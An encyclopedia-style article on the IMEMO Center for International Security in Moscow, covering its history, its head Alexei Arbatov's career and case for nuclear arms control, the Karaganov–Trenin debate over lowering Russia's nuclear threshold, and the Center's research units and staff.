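# The IMEMO Center for International Security: origins, leadership, staff and research

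## IMEMO and how the Center came about

The Center for International Security studies nuclear weapons, arms control and military policy. It is part of the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations, a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, usually called IMEMO after its Russian initials. Alexei Arbatov, a historian who took part in Soviet arms negotiations and later sat in the Russian parliament, has headed the Center since the 1990s.

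IMEMO was founded in 1956 and traces its origins to the Institute of World Economy and World Politics, which existed from 1925 to 1948. Several institutes later split off from IMEMO, including the one for American and Canadian studies. IMEMO employs 375 researchers, 40 of whom hold the Russian doctorate of science, a degree above the ordinary PhD. An older profile on the Russian mathematics portal Math-Net.Ru, *Institute of World Economy and International Relations RAS, Russia*, lists more than 400 researchers and 79 holders of that doctorate. It also lists nine fields of research, from economic theory to the politics of the Third World, with "military and strategic problems" eighth.

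The institute has always written for both the government and the public, and some of its directors later became political leaders. Alexander Yakovlev, director from 1983 to 1985, became Mikhail Gorbachev's ally in the reforms known as perestroika. Yevgeny Primakov, who succeeded him and served until 1989, later became Russia's prime minister. The institute has been named after Primakov since 2015.

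### Strategic stability, arms control and New START

Arbatov (2021), in *Идеи академика А.Д. Сахарова и стратегическая стабильность* ("Academician A. D. Sakharov's Ideas and Strategic Stability"), defines nuclear deterrence as holding back other powers' aggression by threatening to use nuclear weapons. Strategic stability is more demanding, because it requires that neither nuclear power have an incentive to strike first. Two countries that deter each other would still lack it if each could destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground, because each would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

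Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev officially defined the term in a joint statement of June 1990. They agreed to seek treaties that would remove the incentives for a first strike, make each side's forces better able to survive one, and set a suitable relation between offensive missiles and missile defences. One measure they named was putting fewer warheads on each missile. A missile in a silo with ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of its own.

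Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, with rules for checking that the parties keep to them. Unlike disarmament, it allows the parties to keep weapons in known numbers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences in this way. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and abolished a whole class of missiles. After the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, Arbatov (2020) warned in *Вооружения и дипломатия* ("Weapons and Diplomacy") that the whole system of nuclear arms control, built over fifty years, might collapse.

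New START was the last treaty to limit the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and it let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

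### Security research at IMEMO before the Center

Researchers at IMEMO were working on arms limitation in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union and the United States signed their first agreements on strategic weapons. The historian Petr Cherkasov, a member of the institute's staff, covers those years in *«Золотой век» в формате застоя* ("A 'Golden Age' in the Form of Stagnation"), a chapter of his history of IMEMO. The institute then worked under eight official headings, most of them about capitalism. Security came under the fifth, on international relations and peaceful coexistence, which included the politics of limiting strategic arms as well as détente, American foreign policy and regional conflicts.

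Primakov, then a deputy director, ran this line of work until 1977, when he left for the Institute of Oriental Studies. Oleg Bykov took over the work. Bykov had come to IMEMO in 1964 from the Soviet peace movement, where he had interpreted at Nikita Khrushchev's talks with the American publisher Norman Cousins. In his memoir, *Годы в науке, дипломатии, борьбе за мир* ("Years in Science, Diplomacy, Fight for Peace"), Bykov writes that he stayed in the post for more than twenty years and supervised the institute's research on international politics and military policy.

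Researchers could write more freely for the leadership than for the public. Open books and articles had to carry the party's line. Forecasts for the leadership were closed documents, and Bykov told Cherkasov that the directors seldom changed more than their style, because officials would use them in making policy and they did not need the propaganda that open publications required. Even a closed forecast had to fit the doctrine of a coming transition from capitalism to communism, and writing one on political or military matters carried some risk. It is also doubtful whether this candour had much influence. Looking back, Bykov thought that Soviet policymakers had ignored critical analysis and warnings, even from sources with more authority than his own institute.

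Primakov had seen brainstorming sessions at Western research centres, and from the early 1970s he ran a version of them in Moscow, called situational analysis, which suited the closed side of the work. Specialists from IMEMO and other institutes met invited government experts to discuss a chosen topic, and an editing group then wrote up the conclusions, including dissenting opinions. After Primakov returned as director in 1985, he usually left the sessions on military policy to Bykov.

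Some of the military work was even more secret. In a May 1992 interview with Metta Spencer, *Sergei Blagovolin (military data), 1992*, the IMEMO researcher Sergei Blagovolin said that for years he had belonged to a classified department inside the Academy of Sciences that worked exclusively for the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces. It is unclear how that department relates to the units that later made up the Center.

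In its open work, IMEMO became an organiser of Soviet disarmament studies. In 1978 it and the institute for American studies published a book on current problems of disarmament. A year later the Academy, the state committee for science and technology and the official Soviet Peace Committee set up a joint council for research on peace and disarmament. IMEMO's director, Nikolai Inozemtsev, chaired the council, and Bykov was one of his deputies. IMEMO organised the council's work and prepared its publications, which appeared in five languages for readers at home and abroad.

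The subject became more important under Gorbachev. According to Bykov, Yakovlev had already given priority to work showing that an unchecked arms race was futile and dangerous, and Primakov turned the institute toward deep cuts in weapons and the idea that the Soviet Union needed only enough force to defend itself. Cherkasov (2013), in *Return of Primakov (1985–1989)*, writes that perestroika required the institute to reorganise its structure. In work for the Pentagon, analysts at the American research organisation RAND linked the Academy's social science institutes more broadly to an "unprecedented infusion of pluralism into Soviet defense politics".

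This reorganisation probably included a disarmament department, though there is surprisingly little about it in accounts of the period. Bykov, who oversaw the field, does not name one. The best evidence is *Arbatov Alexey*, a biography by the Luxembourg Forum, an international group concerned with preventing nuclear catastrophe. According to the biography, Arbatov headed a section at IMEMO from 1983 to 1985 and a department from 1985 to 1994, but neither is named. The publications of those years are consistent with a disarmament department. The US government's translation service, JPRS (1988), picked out an article on military command and communications as a factor in strategic stability, which Arbatov and his colleague Alexander Savelyev had published in IMEMO's journal in December 1987. In the same issue, L. Tolkunov wrote about how reliance on computers raises the risk of nuclear war.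 IMEMO had also begun a yearbook on disarmament and security, whose 1987 edition, *Razoruženie i bezopasnostʹ 1987* (Primakov, 1989), ran to 800 pages. Arbatov therefore very likely led the disarmament department from 1985 or soon after, but its exact name and founding date remain uncertain.

### When the Center was formed

No order founding the Center has been found, and IMEMO's own history gives no date for it. The remaining sources are biographies of Arbatov, which differ. *Arbatov, Alexey G*, from the PIR Center, a Russian organisation that works on nuclear non-proliferation, lists him as head of the IMEMO Center since 1994. The Luxembourg Forum's biography first mentions the IMEMO Center under the year 1997. Arbatov sits on the PIR Center's advisory board and helps to run the Luxembourg Forum, so both organisations were in a position to get the date right.

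The two accounts can be reconciled if the department became the Center in 1994. The Luxembourg Forum's list ends Arbatov's time as department head that year, and the PIR Center says he took over the Center then. The 1997 entry also covers a consultancy at the Foreign Ministry, and the year may refer to that. But Arbatov also entered the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in 1994, so he could have given up his department to take his seat and returned to lead a new unit three years later. The first explanation is more likely because he is known to have later held a Duma seat and an IMEMO post at the same time, but this evidence doesn't settle the question.

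The evidence for his holding both posts raises a further difficulty, about the name. It comes from a collection of IMEMO papers in English, Baranovsky and Kaliadine (2001), *Russia*. Its list of contributors, printed in March 2001, has Arbatov as a Duma member and as director of the "IMEMO Centre for Political and Military Forecasts". Alexandre Kaliadine, who co-edited the book, was his deputy there. The present name must therefore have come later, or at least have settled later, and both biographies seem to have carried it back into the 1990s. It was in use by September 2015, when SIPRI, in *Institute of World Economy and International Relations, Moscow, September 2015*, reported a speech by Arbatov as head of the Center for International Security. (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.)

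The Center was probably formed from Arbatov's old department, and the yearbook supports this. IMEMO describes a recent edition as the collective work of the Center's experts and says the previous one marked thirty years since the first, so the series began in the 1980s. The Center did not absorb everyone in the field at once. In 2001 Savelyev, Arbatov's co-author of 1987, headed a section in a separate Department of Strategic Analysis. The Center now has its own disarmament department, headed by Andrey Zagorsky, according to his profile at the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC).

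### A state institute and its independence

IMEMO is a state body, and since 2016 its legal name has begun with the words "Federal State Budgetary Scientific Institution". A 2013 reform put the budgets and property of the Academy of Sciences' institutes, including IMEMO, under the federal government, which now manages them through the Ministry of Science and Higher Education. The reform left the Academy with scientific oversight.

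IMEMO depended on the state budget, so it suffered most when the state had no money. Bykov recalls that in the 1990s the director, Vladlen Martynov, had to look for any legal way to cover the institute's expenses. Hardly any young researchers joined, the institute published less, and the leadership asked for fewer analyses. Foreign partners helped with some of the security work. From 1993 IMEMO and SIPRI jointly produced a Russian edition of SIPRI's yearbook on armaments, to which IMEMO added a supplement of its own papers. The Geneva Centre for the Democratic Control of Armed Forces supported the 2001 English collection.

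The Academy handled appointments, with the party closely involved. In 1977 the Academy's Presidium, its governing board, made Bykov deputy director on Inozemtsev's recommendation. The institute's sections, departments and academic council drew up the research plans, but the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers could alter them. The roles of scholar and official could overlap. From 1981 to 1986, while supervising IMEMO's military research, Bykov also represented the Soviet Union in two United Nations expert bodies on disarmament and confidence-building, with instructions from the foreign and defence ministries.

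The institute could still get into serious trouble. Between 1975 and 1985 its theorists wrote ten versions of a major work on the theory of international relations, but never published it. Nikolai Kosolapov, who helped write it, told Cherkasov that the party would not accept a theory that might limit its freedom of action. Bykov attributed the decision to Inozemtsev, who he said preferred no book to one full of slogans. In the early 1980s party conservatives attacked the institute, and Bykov blames their campaign for Inozemtsev's early death. He writes that IMEMO was nearly destroyed and that a change in the Kremlin helped to save it. Both Bykov and Cherkasov belonged to the institute and wrote after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when people could gain credit for having resisted. Still, it is hard to explain why the work on theory went unpublished if the researchers had simply written what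 the party wanted.

The best evidence for the years after 1991 is what IMEMO's researchers published. In the collection edited by Baranovsky and Kaliadine, Arbatov calls NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 "a clear act of aggression", which was also Moscow's view. In the same chapter he describes the 1990s as a decade of missed opportunities, above all for Russia, and includes military reform and the conversion of the defence industry among them. Other chapters cover the defence budget and, within months of the loss of the submarine *Kursk*, the condition of the navy. Several of the Center's researchers were also assistants to a member of the Duma at the time, so people who criticised defence policy in print also took part in parliament's work on it.

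## Alexei Arbatov's career and positions

Arbatov came to IMEMO as a postgraduate in the 1970s and has spent most of his career there. He has also been a negotiator, a member of parliament and a researcher at a foreign institute. The PIR Center traces his choice of subject to his first year at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, when he read Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. His first dissertation, in 1976, dealt with the American concept of national security and US nuclear missile policy in the 1960s. A second, on the strategic balance and military policy in the 1970s, earned him the higher Russian doctorate in 1982. His recent articles still draw evidence from those two decades, defending arms control largely by retelling how the superpowers got from a missile race to their first agreements.

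Arbatov was in the Soviet delegation at the START I talks, which led to the 1991 treaty cutting Soviet and US long-range nuclear forces. He also sat on working groups for the INF Treaty, START II and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

### In the State Duma

Arbatov sat in the Duma for Yabloko, a liberal party, from 1994 to 2003. The PIR Center says he became deputy chair of the Duma's defence committee in 1995. The Luxembourg Forum gives 1994, but it uses one pair of dates for both his seat and his committee post, so the PIR Center's date is probably more exact.

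He worked on bills about state secrets, military law and the budget. One of his drafts concerned the legal status of people who take part in armed conflicts. Another would have amended the law on budget classification, which governs how detailed the budget's breakdown of spending is. He also travelled for the committee to combat zones in Chechnya, Dagestan, Tajikistan and Kosovo.

Arbatov initiated the law on financing the strategic nuclear forces, which took effect on 17 July 1999. It dealt with the forces' share of the state defence order, the government's programme of weapons purchases. The law does not fit easily with his reputation as an advocate of arms control. His biographers name it but do not say what sums or guarantees it required.

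Arbatov probably wrote the law because of START II. The treaty, signed by Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, which carried a large part of Russia's warheads. Russia would have had to build new single-warhead missiles to stay level with the United States, at a time when the state was very short of money. A deputy who wanted the treaty therefore had good reason to secure the funds first, if only to answer colleagues who feared that it would leave Russia weaker. The law is also consistent with strategic stability, which low numbers of weapons alone do not guarantee.

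The Duma ratified START II in April 2000, nine months after the law took effect. Arbatov was deputy chair of the committee and had worked on the treaty, but his biographers do not record what he did to get it ratified. The treaty never entered into force, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

### Posts in Moscow and abroad

Within three months of leaving the Duma, Arbatov joined the Carnegie Moscow Center, the Russian branch of an American research foundation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Former Duma Deputy Alexei Arbatov Joins Carnegie Moscow Center* (2004) announced that he would run its nuclear non-proliferation project and examine how the recognised nuclear powers work against non-proliferation. He kept his post at IMEMO. Carnegie already called his unit there the Center for International Security, so the unit probably took its present name between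 2001 and 2004.

His Carnegie residency lasted until 2017, according to *Alexey Arbatov*, a profile by his Swedish publisher, Bokförlaget Stolpe. Carnegie was still publishing his work in 2019, and its Moscow centre has since closed.

Arbatov appears to still hold several other foreign posts, though the evidence is undated. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation, lists him as a member of its board, vice president of the Luxembourg Forum and a board member of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. The Luxembourg Forum instead calls him deputy chairman of its organising committee, and also lists him on SIPRI's Governing Board. NTI omits the SIPRI seat, so it may have lapsed. He previously served on two international commissions, one on weapons of mass destruction under the former UN weapons inspector Hans Blix and the other on non-proliferation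 and disarmament.

The Russian Academy of Sciences elected Arbatov a corresponding member in 2003 and a full member in 2011. He has sat on Yabloko's political committee since 2008. NTI also lists him as a member of the Foreign Ministry's scientific council and of the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, whose honorary chairman, Sergei Karaganov, is his most persistent opponent.

Arbatov turned 75 in January 2026 and very probably still heads the Center. The PIR Center's entry on him, marked December 2025, lists him in that post, and there has been no sign of a successor. He edited the Center's latest annual survey, *Strategic Review 2025*, by Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues (2026), which went to press the following month. In May the Gorbachev Foundation reported that he had joined Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov at a round table on strategic stability without arms control, part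 of a conference honouring his father, Georgy Arbatov, the first director of the institute for American studies.

### The case for treaties

Arbatov doubts that deterrence can keep the peace by itself. In a 2010 article in *Russia in Global Affairs*, he counted at least four occasions when the great powers came to the brink of nuclear war: over Suez in 1956, Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and the Middle East in 1973. In Cuba, he argued, luck mattered more than caution. The United States had planned an air strike on the missile sites for early November, and Soviet crews could have fitted nuclear warheads quickly and fired. Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes and had authority to use them if the US Navy attacked. Fear restrained both governments, but deterrence had also helped cause the crisis, because Moscow had sent the missiles to offset a growing American lead.

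He explains the weakness of deterrence more fully in *Nuclear Metamorphoses* (2023), which the Russian International Affairs Council published in English. Before a government can order weapons for deterrence, it has to name an enemy, decide how much damage that enemy would find unacceptable, list targets and calculate how many of its own weapons would survive an attack and reach them. This is planning for a nuclear war, and in a crisis such plans can push leaders into starting one.

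Treaties interrupt this process by changing the weapons planners have to work with. Arbatov suggests as a rule of thumb that weapons under treaty limits mainly serve deterrence, while weapons outside them are mainly for fighting. He admits that the rule is rough, and it is probably too neat, since a missile stays in the war plans after a treaty counts it. He is more convincing when he makes the narrower claim that limits and inspections reduce what a first strike could achieve and let each side know what the other has.

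*Weapons and Diplomacy* draws mostly on historical evidence. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that a further arms race was pointless because each superpower could now do unacceptable damage even after absorbing a first strike. Five years later the two countries limited missile defences and froze the number of their missiles. They then put several warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads grew fivefold. START I cut warheads by about 40%, and inspectors examined the front ends of missiles to count the warheads. New START returned the total to roughly its level before multiple-warhead missiles. In *Nuclear Boomerang*, a more recent article, Arbatov credits the whole system of agreements with helping to cut the world's arsenals almost tenfold.

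It is harder to show that the treaties prevented a war. Arbatov's "golden age" of arms control ran from the mid-1980s to the late 2000s, when Moscow and Washington were on unusually good terms, and good relations could explain both the treaties and the calm. At the May 2026 round table, Pavel Palazhchenko, Gorbachev's former interpreter, stressed how closely arms control depends on political relations. Three of Arbatov's four crises came before the agreements of 1972, but so did the quieter decade after the Cuban missile crisis, so the timing of the crises doesn't settle the matter either.

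Two episodes support Arbatov. The superpowers signed the 1972 agreements while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. They also observed the 1979 SALT II treaty until late 1986, although the United States had refused to ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Hostile governments can evidently keep to arms limits. The treaties therefore probably lowered the risk of war, but nobody can say by how much.

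### More than two nuclear powers

In 2020 Arbatov defended bilateral nuclear limits against the common objection that they make little sense when nine countries have nuclear weapons. His main argument was that the two superpowers' share of the world's nuclear weapons had fallen only from 98% to 91% since 1990. Because the total shrank enormously over that period, most of the change in share came from their own cuts and not from growth elsewhere. He added that nobody had ever proposed an intelligible scheme for limiting many countries' weapons at once, and he suspected that the idea served as an excuse to drop bilateral talks.

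Arbatov made an exception for China, which had the money and industry to multiply its arsenal and kept the arsenal's size secret. But a three-way agreement would require much larger concessions from Russia and the United States than from China, and neither was ready to make them. He therefore wanted Moscow and Washington to negotiate first. He had already argued in *A New Era of Arms Control* (Arbatov, 2019) that any careful move to a wider format depended on bilateral limits.

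Bogdanov and colleagues describe a steady Chinese build-up on land, at sea and in the air, and a common belief in Washington that China wants at least parity. Arbatov's emphasis has changed. In *Controlling Nuclear Arms in a Multipolar World* (2024), he calls the move to a multilateral format indispensable for saving the system. He blames the lack of progress on a failure to consider how deterrence works among several states. India, for example, has to deter both Pakistan and China, so a ceiling that suits one relationship may not suit the other.

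The two positions are compatible if a US-Russian treaty is a first step toward a wider one. The main weakness in Arbatov's case is now that it offers little guidance if Washington rejects any treaty that leaves China free to expand its arsenal.

### What he proposes after New START

Arbatov (2020), in *Saving Strategic Arms Control*, traced the decay of the treaty system to several years of neglect. In *Weapons and Diplomacy*, published the same year, he set out what the next treaties should contain:

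- A successor to New START would count all air-launched missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and would treat hypersonic gliders like the ballistic missiles that launch them.
- Russia and the United States would keep intermediate-range missiles out of Europe. Each would let the other inspect the systems in dispute, which were a Russian cruise missile and the American missile defence launchers in Romania and Poland.
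- Short-range nuclear weapons would go into central storage away from the troops, once new limits on conventional forces made that possible.
- Countries would stop testing anti-satellite weapons against real targets in space, and Moscow and Washington would promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems through computer networks.

Most of these ideas are practical because they adapt methods tried in earlier treaties. The exception is the last pledge, which nobody could verify. Arbatov compares it with the promise not to aim missiles at one another, which is also impossible to verify but has, he thinks, had a calming effect.

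Arbatov has since had to scale back his proposals. Arbatov (2015) had hoped that both countries would promise unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first. By 2023 he was asking for a ceasefire in Ukraine, then the restoration of New START, then talks on what should follow it in 2026. None of this happened before the treaty expired. On the day it expired, Subbotin (2026) noted in *The world will not collapse on February 5* that the United States had not answered Russia's offer to observe the treaty's numerical limits for at least another year. In *Nuclear Disarmament as a Vanishing Scenery*, Arbatov (2025) warns of "global nuclear chaos" if a multipolar world fails to build a new system of limits.

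### Karaganov, Trenin and the nuclear threshold

Karaganov, a political scientist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, has argued with Arbatov about this since at least 2010. In *Sergei Karaganov's Response* (2010), he called Arbatov's logic a relic of the 1960s to 1980s and said that arms control had become a way of keeping the arms race going. He wrote that a few warheads able to reach American territory would be enough to deter a US attack, and that each country could decide for itself what else it needed. He also thought that nuclear weapons were the only mark of great-power status within Russia's reach. Arbatov concedes that both sides built up quickly under the early agreements, which supports Karaganov's view of the 1970s, but the deep cuts after 1987 are much harder to fit into Karaganov's account.

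In 2019 Karaganov and his colleague Dmitry Suslov proposed that Russia, China and the United States hold open-ended talks on doctrine, trust and avoiding clashes, instead of negotiating treaties with fixed numerical limits. Arbatov replied that governments had held such talks for ten years without negotiating new limits, and had achieved nothing. Those years were not quite a fair test, because relations were collapsing for other reasons, but Karaganov and Suslov offered no example of such talks working on their own.

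The dispute became far more serious during the war in Ukraine. Karaganov (2023), in *A Difficult but Necessary Decision*, argued that the West had lost its fear of nuclear weapons and would drift into a world war unless Russia revived that fear. He wanted Russia to lower its threshold for nuclear use and move quickly through about two dozen steps of escalation. If the West still did not back down, Russia would have to strike targets in several of the countries helping Ukraine. He did not believe an American president would risk Boston to avenge Poznań. He accepted that even friendly countries would condemn a strike at first, but expected them to forgive the winner.

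Dmitry Trenin supported him nine days later in *Conflict in Ukraine and Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Trenin had directed the Carnegie Moscow Center and was by then a researcher in Arbatov's own Center. He noted that Russian warnings had not stopped the West from moving from anti-tank weapons to the verge of supplying F-16 fighters. He argued that if Western governments took every warning for a bluff, they might end up in a direct war with Russia. This is the strongest part of the case for a lower threshold, since a threat has to be believed to deter anyone.

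Arbatov answered in *Nuclear Metamorphoses* that this kind of reasoning always stops halfway. He argued that the first nuclear explosion in war since 1945 would not end the fighting, and that further exchanges would soon lead to massive strikes. He cited an estimate of 90 million casualties in Russia and the NATO countries from the immediate effects alone. He also ridiculed Karaganov's suggestion of urging people of goodwill to leave the areas around likely targets, saying it would tell the enemy where and when to strike first.

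Although Trenin supported the plan, his analysis supports Arbatov here. He thought the United States would probably answer a Russian strike with a painful non-nuclear blow, and that Russia would then hit back, this time at America itself. He called this the "point of no return" and stopped there, without describing how the plan could end well.

Arbatov accepts that nuclear threats have had an effect. In his account, NATO has kept its own troops out of Ukraine, and Russia has not attacked the supply routes inside NATO countries. But he objects that threats become more dangerous as they become more believable. The Russian weapons sent to Belarus in 2023 make the warning more convincing but also give NATO a reason to destroy them early in any clash.

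Few prominent Russians publicly supported Karaganov. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted Trenin as his only significant supporter and quoted President Vladimir Putin as saying he saw no need to use nuclear weapons. In *A Preemptive Nuclear Strike? No!*, Ivan Timofeev (2023) also noted that official policy clearly differed from Karaganov's position. The gap narrowed in November 2024, when Putin approved a new deterrence policy with wider conditions for nuclear use.

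In *Strategic stability now rests on fear*, published on the day New START expired, Trenin (2026) declared arms control finished and nuclear multipolarity a fact. This description of 2026 is largely right, but it does not follow that fear alone will work as well as the treaties did. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) concludes that it will not, even if no new arms race follows.

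Arbatov warned in 2020 that the loss of the INF Treaty could set off an uncontrolled arms race. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at a Ukrainian factory in November 2024. In August 2025 it dropped its moratorium on deploying such weapons, citing American preparations to place similar missiles in Germany and the Philippines. Bogdanov and colleagues expect deployments by both sides to bring back the danger of the years before 1987, when missiles with very short flight times could have turned any armed clash in Europe into a nuclear one.

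## The Center's mandate, sections and researchers

Arbatov's colleagues at the Center work in two departments and several smaller units, which together cover treaties, nuclear forces, computer networks and the economics of weapons. IMEMO's English pages call the smaller units "sections" or "sectors", apparently two translations of one Russian word. IMEMO's page *Andrei Zagorski*, for instance, lists Andrey Zagorsky as "Head of Sector" in charge of a "Section".

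The closest thing to a written mandate is the list of research fields in IMEMO's *Section for Non-Proliferation and Arms Limitation*. It covers nuclear arms limits and cuts, limits on missile defences, the elimination of chemical weapons, and the bans on biological and toxin weapons. It also includes the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery, and the control of conventional, naval and space weapons.

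This agenda follows the treaties of the Cold War and the years just after it, some of which, including the ABM Treaty, are no longer in force. The non-proliferation part has lasted better because the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear powers, is still in force. IMEMO reported that the Center held a workshop on 14 April 2026 on Russia's priorities for the treaty's eleventh review conference.

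The list omits computer networks, defence spending and new weapons technology, which other units cover. The subjects of those units have to be inferred from their names and their researchers' work.

| Unit | Head | Subjects | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Disarmament and Conflict Resolution Studies | Andrey Zagorsky, since 2011 | Arms control, European security | March 2023 |
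| Section for Non-Proliferation and Arms Limitation | Andrey Zagorsky | The four fields listed above | April 2026 |
| Group of Information Security Problems | Natalia Romashkina | Military threats to computer networks and infrastructure | March 2026 |
| Section of Military-Political Analysis and Research Projects | Probably Sergey Oznobishchev | Nuclear deterrence, missile defence, military uses of space | January 2026 |
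| Strategic Analysis and Forecast Sector | Konstantin Bogdanov | Strategic forces, the spread of missiles | Undated |
| Department of Military and Economic Security Research | Uncertain | Defence economies | December 2018 |
| Sector of Military Economy and Innovations | Uncertain | Military research and development, new weapons | January 2026 |

IMEMO's staff pages show a column of current news beside text that may be years old, so a page that was live in April 2026 can still have an outdated staff list. The latest item in Zagorsky's entry, for example, is from 2012.

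### Disarmament and information security

The disarmament department existed before Zagorsky led it. *Alexander A. Pikayev*, an undated author's note in the American magazine Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, names Pikayev as the department's director. He also ran a project on the Global Partnership, an international programme to secure and destroy weapons of mass destruction and their materials. He edited a report on the programme that IMEMO published in 2009, so Zagorsky may have succeeded him directly.

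Zagorsky came from diplomacy and university administration. He graduated from MGIMO in 1981 and earned a first research degree in history in 1985. From 1987 to 1991 he advised Soviet delegations to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, the East-West forum that later became the OSCE. He was then a vice-rector of MGIMO for seven years and worked for several foreign institutions, including the EastWest Institute in Prague and the Moscow office of Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. PIR Center's *Zagorski, Andrei V*, marked March 2023, lists both of his posts at the IMEMO Center.

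His publications are more about how states negotiate than about weapons. In 1989 he and M. M. Lebedeva published a textbook on analysing international negotiations. In 2012 he helped draft a report, initiated by the foreign ministers of Russia, Germany, Poland and France, on a common security community for Europe and Eurasia, though little of that project remains since the war in Ukraine. In 2013 he co-edited a book on cooperation in the Arctic.

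Zagorsky's section lists four other researchers: Stanislav Ivanov, Sergey Rastoltsev, Sergey Zavriev and Dmitry Trenin. Trenin, a former army officer, was at the Center by June 2023, when he published the article supporting Karaganov, his best-known work of this period. He is a surprising member of a section on arms limitation, since he considers arms control finished. If the list is current, the Center does not require its researchers to agree with its head.

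Researchers on chemical and biological weapons need different training. Natalia Kalinina, a doctor of medical sciences, worked at a health ministry institute for hygiene and toxicology from 1971 to 1993. She then spent thirteen years in government, partly as an assistant to the prime minister. PIR Center's *Kalinina, Natalia I* listed her as a senior researcher at the Center in March 2023, and her 2012 book for IMEMO covers national and international problems of biological safety. Zagorsky's section covers biological weapons but does not list her, so she may belong to another unit or have since left.

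The information security group probably belongs to the same department. IMEMO's page *Group of Information Security Problems*, online in March 2026, lists only two members, Natalia Romashkina and Victor Mizin. Romashkina has a research degree in political science and the title of professor. Her undated profile in the economic research database RePEc, *Nataliya Romashkina*, lists 41% of her affiliation with IMEMO, 41% with the Higher School of Economics, and the rest with the Academy of Military Sciences and two universities. In a representative article, Romashkina treats military sites as part of a country's critical infrastructure and argues that protecting them from attack through information technology has become one of today's main problems.

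### Nuclear forces and forecasting

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general, has first-hand knowledge of the Russian nuclear forces. Born in Leningrad in 1936, he studied at several naval schools, one of which had a missile faculty, and graduated in 1958. For the next four years he was a test engineer at the navy's missile range, where he took part in the first Soviet underwater launches of ballistic missiles. In 1962 he joined the defence ministry's Fourth Central Research Institute, which did research for the strategic missile forces. He stayed for 39 years and headed the institute from 1993 to 2001.

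Mikhail Strelets describes this work in *An Intellectual at the Forefront of Ensuring the Security of the Fatherland* (2023). The institute used mathematical models to justify which missiles the country should develop, what they had to be capable of and what mix of nuclear forces it should have. Dvorkin also drew up criteria for comparing the two superpowers' strategic forces. Warhead counts alone are a poor measure of the balance, because a warhead on a hidden submarine is much harder to destroy than one in a silo. He was an expert adviser on four treaties, from SALT II to START II.

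Dvorkin did not always get his way. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old R-12 and R-14 missiles with large numbers of the Pioneer, a new three-warhead missile that NATO called the SS-20. Dvorkin, then head of a department at the institute, thought the plan irrational. He proposed a mobile missile with a single warhead, which would enter service only as the old missiles were retired. This would have cost much less and might have kept NATO from deploying accurate American missiles in Europe in response, but the leadership went ahead with the Pioneer.

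Strelets interviewed Dvorkin and openly admires him, so hindsight may have influenced the story. But the proposal is a good example of strategic stability in practice, since mobile missiles with single warheads would have given the other side less reason to strike first.

Dvorkin has been a chief research fellow at the Center since 2001. He turned 90 on 12 January 2026, and PIR Center's *Vladimir Dvorkin celebrates his 90th birthday* (2026) still lists him in that post, in the Section of Military-Political Analysis and Research Projects. His representative work is *Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (2006), a book he wrote with Arbatov on US-Russian nuclear relations. An author's note in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describes him as a main drafter of the nuclear section of Russia's military doctrine. In 2019 he published an article titled "Russia's Military Doctrine Needs Updating".

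Sergey Oznobishchev probably heads Dvorkin's section. The Luxembourg Forum's undated *Oznobishchev Sergey* lists him as the head of a division at IMEMO without naming it, and this section is the closest to his subject among the units with no known head. He was at the institute for American and Canadian studies from 1973 to 1996, where he led the arms control section and then a separate centre also called the Center for International Security. In 1989 and 1990 he was an expert with the Soviet delegation at the Vienna talks on conventional forces in Europe. From 1998 to 2001 he ran the Academy of Sciences' organisational and research department.

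Much of Oznobishchev's work at IMEMO has been editorial. He, Arbatov and two younger colleagues edited the SIPRI supplement *Russia: Arms Control, Disarmament and International Security* (2020), which covers topics from strategic arms control to the military use of artificial intelligence.

Konstantin Bogdanov has a PhD in engineering and heads the Strategic Analysis and Forecast Sector, according to an undated Russia in Global Affairs page, *Konstantin V. Bogdanov*. He is the first-named author of *Strategic Review 2025*, so he was very probably still at the Center in early 2026. The sector's origins are unclear. Its name shares words with both the Center's 2001 name, which included "Forecasts", and the Department of Strategic Analysis, where Alexander Savelyev worked at the time. Savelyev later co-edited IMEMO's *Military-economic and military-political security research* (2018), the papers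 of a conference the Center held in October 2017, so the Center may have absorbed his old department by then.

### The economics of weapons

The Department of Military and Economic Security Research studies how countries fund and develop weapons. According to the papers IMEMO published, the department held a national conference on military-economic development in December 2018, with analysts from other Russian organisations and from Belarus. Ludmila Pankova is the most visible author in this field. IMEMO's catalogue includes her 2003 paper on future space technologies and her 2006 book on innovation in the American defence economy.

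The work is useful to arms control because a new weapon usually appears in budgets and laboratories years before it reaches the armed forces. Pankova, Gusarova and Stefanovich (2023), in *Система организации и управления военно-ориентированными НИОКР в США* ("The System for Organising and Managing Military R&D in the United States"), examine how the US government runs its military research. An analyst who knows that system has a better chance of telling which projects are likely to become weapons, and so what a future treaty would need to cover.

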